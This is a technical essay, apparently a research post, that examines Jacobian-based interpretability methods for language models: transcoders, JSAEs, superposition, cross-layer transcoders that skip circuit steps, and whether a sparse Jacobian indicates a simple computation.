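A perfect match may be the wrong goal, so an alignment of 0.3 is not necessarily poor. Language models probably represent more features than they have neurons, which researchers call superposition. Each feature is then spread over several neurons, and each neuron helps represent several features.

Olah expects superposition to blur the layer's Jacobian. Suppose a single feature is active and spread over ten neurons. The Jacobian should then have one large singular value for that feature and nine small ones for other features that those neurons help represent. A transcoder that matched this Jacobian exactly would need extra active features just to reproduce the nine small values, which are side effects of sharing neurons.

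A direct test would need the singular values of single MLP layers. The closest published measure is a ceiling that Shabalin and Piotrowski calculate. If a transcoder has k active features, its alignment can't exceed

√((σ₁² + … + σ_k²) / (sum of all σᵢ²)),

where σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the layer's singular values in decreasing order. If all 2,560 singular values in Gemma 3 4B were equal, a transcoder with 47 active features could reach an alignment of only 0.14. The measured 0.3 is higher, so the layer's singular values must be quite unequal, which fits Olah's picture. According to Shabalin and Piotrowski, the most active neurons get most of the way to the ceiling. The low rank of transcoder Jacobians therefore explains only part of their poor alignment.

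Jaca and colleagues' figures for single MLP layers don't show how large the tail of small singular values is. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) plots singular values for four language models with 2 to 14 billion parameters and fits power laws to them. A power law declines smoothly, so it has no obvious point where real features end and side effects begin. But these Jacobians run from the middle of each model to its last block and from one token to the next, so they combine many layers.

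The spectrum narrows greatly as layers combine. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* measures the effective rank, which is 100 for a matrix with 100 equal singular values and the rest zero, and lower if some of the 100 are larger than others. In Llama 3.1 8B, whose vectors have 4,096 coordinates, the effective rank was about 436 for the last block and 6.7 for all 32 blocks together. Most of this narrowing comes from training. In OLMo 3 7B, the effective rank across all layers was about 326 at random initialization and 42 after training. Even the figure for one block doesn't answer Olah's question, because a block includes attention and a skip connection as well as the MLP layer.

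Ostrow and colleagues also show why Jacobians should be matched at each data point rather than on average. In their example, the singular values of every matrix decay in the same way, but the singular vectors point in different directions. Averaging many of these matrices gives one whose singular values are nearly equal. The average Jacobian can therefore look unlike the Jacobian at any input.

### Skipped steps between layers

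Cross-layer transcoders, whose features also write to later layers, can be unfaithful in another way, by turning a multi-step circuit into one-step circuits. This matters in practice because *Circuit Tracing* replaces a language model's MLP layers with cross-layer transcoders to draw graphs of how the model reaches an answer.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests cross-layer transcoders on a small network that computes a logical function in two steps. The inputs a, b, c and d are each 1 or −1. The first layer computes whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d, and the second layer computes whether both are true. The trained cross-layer transcoder reproduced every output without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features activated on whole combinations of inputs and wrote the final answer directly.

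The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut because having an active feature write to another layer adds little to the penalty, while activating a second feature adds much more.

Whether Jacobian matching could prevent the shortcut depends on which Jacobian we match. For the input (1, −1, 1, −1), where both answers are yes, the first layer computes e = ReLU(a − b − 1) = 1 and g = ReLU(c − d − 1) = 1, and the second layer computes ReLU(e + g − 1) = 1. We omit two neurons that are off here. Near this input, the result equals a − b + c − d − 3. A single first-layer feature, ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3), has the same output and the same four derivatives there, so matching the Jacobian from the network's inputs to its final output would not detect the skipped step.

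The Jacobian of the second layer alone would reveal the difference. The derivative of the final answer with respect to e is 1 in the original but 0 in the replacement, where the answer no longer depends on e. Setting e to zero confirms this, since the original's answer changes to 0 and the replacement's stays at 1. But matching every layer's own Jacobian would also penalize a cross-layer transcoder when several layers really do build one feature together, which is the case it was designed for.

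It is harder to tell how often real models are affected, because nobody knows their true circuits. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that in two public cross-layer transcoders, features that write more to later layers tend to resemble neurons less, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93. Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders can also lead to conflicting explanations of the same behavior. When Gemma 2 2B completes the text of a well-known software license, the per-layer transcoder shows general grammar features alongside some memorization, while the cross-layer transcoder shows almost pure memorization.

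## Does a sparse Jacobian mean a simpler computation?

Researchers who study language models want sparse Jacobians because they hope to find computations that a person can follow. That hope depends on four claims:

- If each output depends on few inputs, the Jacobian is sparse.
- If the Jacobian is sparse, each output depends on few inputs.
- A computation in which each output depends on few inputs is simple enough to understand.
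- Training gives language models computations of this kind.

Farnik and colleagues note that a sparse computational graph guarantees a sparse Jacobian, but that a sparse Jacobian doesn't guarantee a sparse graph. They rely on experiments for evidence that the sparse Jacobians they find reflect sparse computation.

### From a sparse graph to a sparse Jacobian

*Sparser, Better, Faster, Stronger* (Hill and Dalle, 2025) describes software that finds the zeros of a Jacobian before computing it. The software labels every number in a program with the set of inputs it depends on. The input xⱼ starts with the set {j}. When an operation combines two numbers, the result gets the union of their sets, so x₁ + x₂ has {1, 2} and (x₁ + x₂)x₃ has {1, 2, 3}. By the chain rule, a number's derivative with respect to any input outside its set is zero.

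One test program simulates a chemical reaction on a grid, where each cell interacts only with its neighbors. Each output depends on about six inputs, however fine the grid is. The largest version has 73,728 inputs and as many outputs, so 99.99% of the Jacobian's entries are zero. Columns that have no nonzero entries in the same row can share a forward-mode pass, so recovering the whole matrix takes 10 passes instead of 73,728.

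The guarantee weakens when a computation has many steps, because each output can depend on more inputs. If every operation combines two numbers, ten operations in a row can produce an output that depends on 2¹⁰ = 1,024 inputs. A JSAE largely avoids this problem because it covers a single layer.

### Zeros that hide a dependency

It is much easier to find functions whose Jacobian is sparse even though their outputs depend on many inputs. The table includes some of these, along with a very simple function with a dense Jacobian.

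| Function | Jacobian | Inputs that matter | Length of description |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of 1,000 inputs | 1,000 entries of 1 | All 1,000 | One line |
| ab, at (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Both | One line |
| The larger of a and b, at (2, 1) | (1, 0) | Both | One line |
| The smaller of 1 and a + b, at (1, 1) | (0, 0) | Both | One line |
| 20 inputs rounded to 0 or 1, then looked up in a random table | All zeros | All 20 | About a million bits |

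The lookup table has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 entries, and if they are random, it has no shorter description. Yet its derivatives are zero everywhere except at the rounding borders, where they don't exist. Hill and Dalle classify rounding as an operation that doesn't depend on its argument, which is correct for computing derivatives but would be a bad description of what the program does. A smooth network can't contain exact jumps, but it can approximate them, like the contractive autoencoder whose saturated units copied every pixel with almost no slope.

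Checking more inputs exposes some of these cases. At (2, 3), for example, the derivatives of ab are 3 and 2. *Dynamic Sparsity* (Pandaram, Hollenstein and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule for differentiable functions: an entry that is zero at every input rules out a dependency, but an entry that is zero at one input doesn't. Counting exact zeros at one input can therefore make the graph look sparser than it is, but never denser.

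Pandaram and colleagues measured how large this difference is in eight simulated control tasks, such as a robot finger spinning an object. The simulators are differentiable, so the true Jacobian from one state to the next is available. They ran a trained agent for a million steps in each task and counted the entries that stayed at zero throughout. Four of the tasks had none, and in the other four these entries made up 5% to 19% of the matrix. Many more entries were zero some of the time. In the finger task, for example, the Jacobian is sparser while the finger isn't pushing the object, so someone who looked only at those moments would conclude that the finger can't move it.

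### Larger changes to one latent

Farnik and colleagues tested whether near-zero Jacobian entries hide dependencies of this kind in language models. At a given token, they picked an active input latent and an active output latent. They varied the input latent between 0 and about 5, held the other input latents fixed, and recorded how the output latent changed. The median activation of the input latents is 2.5, so this range covers most values that occur in practice.

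Of 10,000 curves, 88% were straight lines. Another 10% had a threshold, where the output was flat up to some point and then followed a straight line, often after a jump. The other 2% had neither shape, and most of those curved gradually. A straight line has the same slope everywhere, so for most pairs one derivative describes the whole relation.

A second test subtracted 1 from the input latent and compared the size of the resulting change in the output latent with the Jacobian entry. The entry predicted the change almost exactly for 97.7% of 10 million pairs at layer 15 of Pythia-410m, and for 97.5% at layer 3 of Pythia-70m. In another 2.1% of cases in Pythia-70m, the entry was near zero but the output latent changed a lot, typically because the input latent had been just above a threshold and subtracting 1 switched the output latent off.

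These tests answer the simplest form of the objection that derivatives only describe local behavior. For most pairs of active latents in these MLP layers, a near-zero Jacobian entry does mean that changing the input latent alone has little effect on the output latent, although the results are weaker than the percentages suggest.

Changing one input latent can affect 32 active output latents, so if 2.1% of pairs have a hidden threshold, each change switches off or sharply changes about 0.7 output latents on average. When an output latent drops out of the top 32, TopK usually selects another to replace it. The test missed these replacements because it didn't sample latents that were inactive at the start. This fits Li's result for whole transformer blocks, where zeroing one latent usually changed which latents were selected one layer later.

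Most entries are also tiny. The median pair in Pythia-410m has an average entry of about 0.0007, so predicting no change would be nearly correct for most pairs. A separate score for strong connections would be more informative. I also wouldn't read too much into the finding that JSAEs have a higher share of straight lines than ordinary SAEs, because the penalty flattens connections and a flat line counts as straight.

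Finally, subtracting 1 from a latent changes the latent a lot but changes the layer's input only slightly. If 32 latents each had an activation of 2.5 and perpendicular decoder vectors, their sum would have a length of 2.5 × √32 ≈ 14. Subtracting 1 from one of them would move this sum by only 7% of its length. The inputs to most neurons would barely change, so we would expect a nearly straight line even in a layer with a lot of curvature.

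### Changes to two latents at once

The product ab is linear in each input when the other is fixed, so both linearity tests would count it as linear. At (2, 3), lowering a by 1 changes the output by −3 and lowering b by 1 changes it by −2, exactly matching the Jacobian. Lowering both takes the output from 6 to 2, a change of −4 rather than the −5 expected from the Jacobian. The failure is worse at (0, 0), where changing either input alone has no effect, however large the change.

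MLP layers can compute something close to a product. For small a and b, four GELU neurons are enough:

GELU(a + b) + GELU(−a − b) − GELU(a − b) − GELU(b − a) ≈ 3.2ab.

These interactions are also the ones interpretability researchers would most like to find, because an output that needs two features together computes a simple logical operation.

A test on pairs would measure what is left after subtracting the separate effects. If a′ and b′ are the changed values, the interaction is

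f(a, b) − f(a′, b) − f(a, b′) + f(a′, b′).

For the product above, this is 6 − 3 − 4 + 2 = 1. It is zero for any sum of a function of a and a function of b. With 32 active input latents there are 496 pairs, so one token takes 529 runs of the layer (one unchanged, 32 with one latent changed and 496 with two). That is feasible on a sample of tokens. Researchers could then check whether the interactions are small compared with the single effects. If they were, the layer would be close to a sum of separate functions, apart from interactions that need three or more latents. For example, the product abc has no pairwise interactions at the origin, so testing pairs there would not detect it. Testing triples as well would mean checking 4,960 more combinations.

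For small changes, there is a closed formula as well. In the notation of the JSAE formula, the second derivative of output latent i with respect to input latents j and l is

Σₙ (EW₂)ᵢₙ φ″(zₙ) (W₁C)ₙⱼ (W₁C)ₙₗ,

where the sum runs over the neurons, zₙ is the input to neuron n, and φ″ is the curvature of the GELU. Two latents interact only through neurons that both of them affect and whose GELU is curved at that point.

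Redundancy is another reason to change several latents together. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses a classic example from philosophy in which two children throw rocks at a bottle, and either rock alone would break it. The bottle still breaks if one throw is taken away, so neither throw looks like a cause. The function min(1, a + b) behaves the same way at a = b = 1, where lowering either input to 0 leaves the output at 1.

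Mueller recommends testing sets of components and also switching on components that are off. The second suggestion matters for JSAEs because the extra TopK sets the derivatives of inactive latents to zero, and the linearity tests left those latents out. However, Mueller writes that no one had yet shown this kind of simultaneous redundancy in a large language model, where several causes usually add up and each has a measurable effect. Language models do have a related problem, in which some attention heads act as backups, taking over when another head is removed.

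Some limited evidence on larger groups of latents comes from SCALAR, a benchmark by Fillingham and colleagues. It recomputes each downstream latent with all of its unconnected upstream latents set to zero together. The best JSAEs scored about 25% and 10% better than ordinary SAEs in the two middle layers of their toy model, but worse in the two outer layers. The gain is modest, and it doesn't show that the weak connections can be safely removed as a group.

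### Where complexity can hide

If a layer passed all of these tests and each output latent did depend on only a few input latents, the layer would be easier to study. But its computation might still not be simple, because counting edges misses several other kinds of complexity.

A sparse Jacobian can leave out computation that happens inside the nodes. If a dictionary has a latent for the sum of 1,000 inputs, a row of 1,000 Jacobian entries becomes a single entry, but the encoder still has to add the inputs. In Pythia-70m, an MLP layer has 2 × 512 × 2,048 ≈ 2.1 million weights, while a pair of SAEs with 16,384 latents each has about 34 million, or 16 times as many. If those weights are counted, the JSAE's description of the layer is much longer than the layer itself. It becomes shorter only if a person can replace the weights of each latent with a brief and accurate label.

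That makes the labels important, and automatic scores are a poor check on them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma and Llama models while keeping the encoder or decoder vectors at or near random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored slightly lower at picking out known concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and slightly higher at targeted edits of the model (0.73 against 0.72). Training a JSAE could therefore favor latents with sparse connections over meaningful ones without a visible drop in the interpretability score.

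Complexity can also end up in the reconstruction error. If an output feature depends on hundreds of input latents, the output SAE can lower the Jacobian penalty by leaving that feature out. The graph then looks simpler because it is missing the feature with the most connections. Comparisons of Jacobian sparsity are therefore fair only between SAEs that reconstruct equally well.

SAEs can also reconstruct activations well while missing most of the features behind them. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with some features far more common than others. They tested four kinds of SAE, and each explained 71% of the variance. Three kinds recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, which JSAEs use, recovered 43%. When all the features were equally common, TopK SAEs recovered 99.9%, while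 one of the other kinds found 3 of the 3,200. TopK is therefore a good choice, but it still missed more than half of the features in the more realistic case, where some were more common than others.

The pattern of connections can change from token to token, and the rule that changes it is part of the computation. In a JSAE, that rule is TopK, which makes an output latent active only if its score is among the 32 highest. Whether a latent is active therefore depends on the scores of up to 65,535 others. The sparse graph for one token shows which connections are active, but not why TopK selected those latents.

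Feature splitting can also leave few active connections on each token but many overall. If the input dictionary has a latent for each species, an output latent for animals in general needs a connection to all of them, but only one of those connections is active in a passage about elephants. The JSAE penalty adds up the active entries token by token, so it doesn't favor a dictionary with a single animal latent over one with a latent for each species.

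Splitting can also make a graph look more complicated than the model is, when separately trained SAEs divide the same feature differently. Fillingham and colleagues point out that spurious connections also arise when one SAE lacks a feature or has a more specific latent that absorbs part of the feature's role. The number of edges can therefore overstate or understate the model's complexity, even when every edge passes a causal test.

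### Trained models and random ones

If language models learn sparse computations, a method that finds such computations should find fewer of them in an untrained model. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson et al., 2025) shows that common SAE scores fail this check. It compared SAEs trained on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters to SAEs trained on copies with random weights. The interpretability scores were similar in many settings, especially for the larger models.

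As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's input vector with fresh noise every time the token appeared, and the scores fell to near chance. The scores on random models therefore seem to come from structure in the text, which random layers largely preserve. They did find that in trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in random models they mostly kept responding to one or a few.

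Farnik and colleagues ran the same kind of check on Jacobians. At layer 15 of Pythia-410m and layer 3 of Pythia-70m, they counted the entries above several small thresholds in trained models and in copies with re-initialized weights. The trained models had fewer large entries, both with ordinary SAEs and with JSAEs. The penalty also made a bigger relative difference in the trained models. If this result holds up, Jacobian sparsity reflects learned structure that interpretability scores do not capture.

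A reader of the work objected that counting Jacobian entries above a threshold can't distinguish a sparser Jacobian from one with smaller entries. If training only multiplied an MLP layer's output by a small constant, the trained layer would look sparser than the random one, but its computation would be no sparser.

Rescaling could produce the other finding too. Suppose the entries follow bell curves centered on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.04 for ordinary SAEs and 0.02 for JSAEs. Here are the shares of entries above 0.01 in size:

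| | Ordinary SAEs | JSAEs | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random layer | 80% | 62% | 1.3 |
| The same layer with its output divided by 4 | 32% | 4.6% | 7 |

The penalty seems to work far better in the second row only because the threshold falls in a different part of the curves.

How plausible this explanation is depends on how the random weights are chosen. In two of their three kinds of random model, Heap and colleagues drew new weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. Doing this for the Jacobian comparison would rule out smaller weights in the trained layer, but not smaller slopes. Suppose half of the neurons are active in the random layer and a tenth in the trained one, and the paths through them have random signs. The typical entry would then be √5 ≈ 2.2 times smaller in the trained layer, which would cut the JSAE share in the first row from 62% to 26%.

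The same reader also argued that the choice of coordinates matters, because stretching the activations along one feature's direction would change even a measure that ignores overall scale.

The paper's first author agreed with much of this and was open to reporting more data on the comparison, but did not consider it a central claim. It appears in the paper's abstract, however, as evidence that language models learn sparse computation. The author also said the team had decided against dividing the Jacobian by its L2 norm because that norm depends too much on the many small entries. The L4 norm or the largest entry seemed more promising.

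Dividing the L1 norm by the L4 norm can reflect a reduction in small entries more fully than dividing it by the L2 norm. For example, if one of 1,024 entries is 0.4 and the rest are 0.01, halving the small entries lowers the L1 norm by 48%. The L4 norm stays at 0.4, so the ratio of L1 to L4 also falls by 48%. The L2 norm falls by 16%, so the ratio of L1 to L2 falls by only 38%.

All of these norms depend on the choice of coordinates. A partial remedy would be to multiply each entry by the typical activation of its input latent and divide it by that of its output latent, so that rescaling either latent wouldn't change the result. Two published pairs have similar raw entries, 0.40 for the negative contractions and 0.33 for "there", but scaling them by the peak activations in their top passages gives about 1.2 and 0.04.

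Farnik and colleagues have evidence that their penalty does more than shrink the Jacobian. They compared JSAEs with ordinary SAEs on the same trained model, at layer 4 of Pythia-70m, and found that the JSAEs reduced the low Lp norms much more than the high ones. This supports the claim that the penalty makes Jacobians sparser, but it doesn't test whether trained models have sparser Jacobians than random ones. Running the same Lp comparison on trained and random models would be easy, and until someone does, I think the claim about training remains unproven.

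Pandaram and colleagues trained small networks, with two layers of 512 units, to predict the next state in the simulated control tasks, where the true Jacobian is known. The trained networks had a larger share of near-zero Jacobian entries than untrained ones, but the share was still orders of magnitude below the true one. An L1 penalty on the Jacobian raised the share further but made the predictions worse. Penalizing only the entries that should be zero raised it without harming the predictions, but that requires knowing the true Jacobian, which nobody knows for a language model. The threshold for near-zero entries was strict, at one millionth, so many small entries may not have counted. Still, these results suggest that a network can learn to predict a sparse system without computing sparsely.

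Estimates for whole language models conflict. *Sparse or Dense?* found no evidence of pervasive sparsity, but *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (2026) reports it in ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. It describes a phase in which each operation added to a subgraph strongly affects the prediction. This phase begins with subgraphs one ten-thousandth the size of the full model. Since the full model has several billion operations, even the smallest of these subgraphs has several hundred thousand and would be hard to read.
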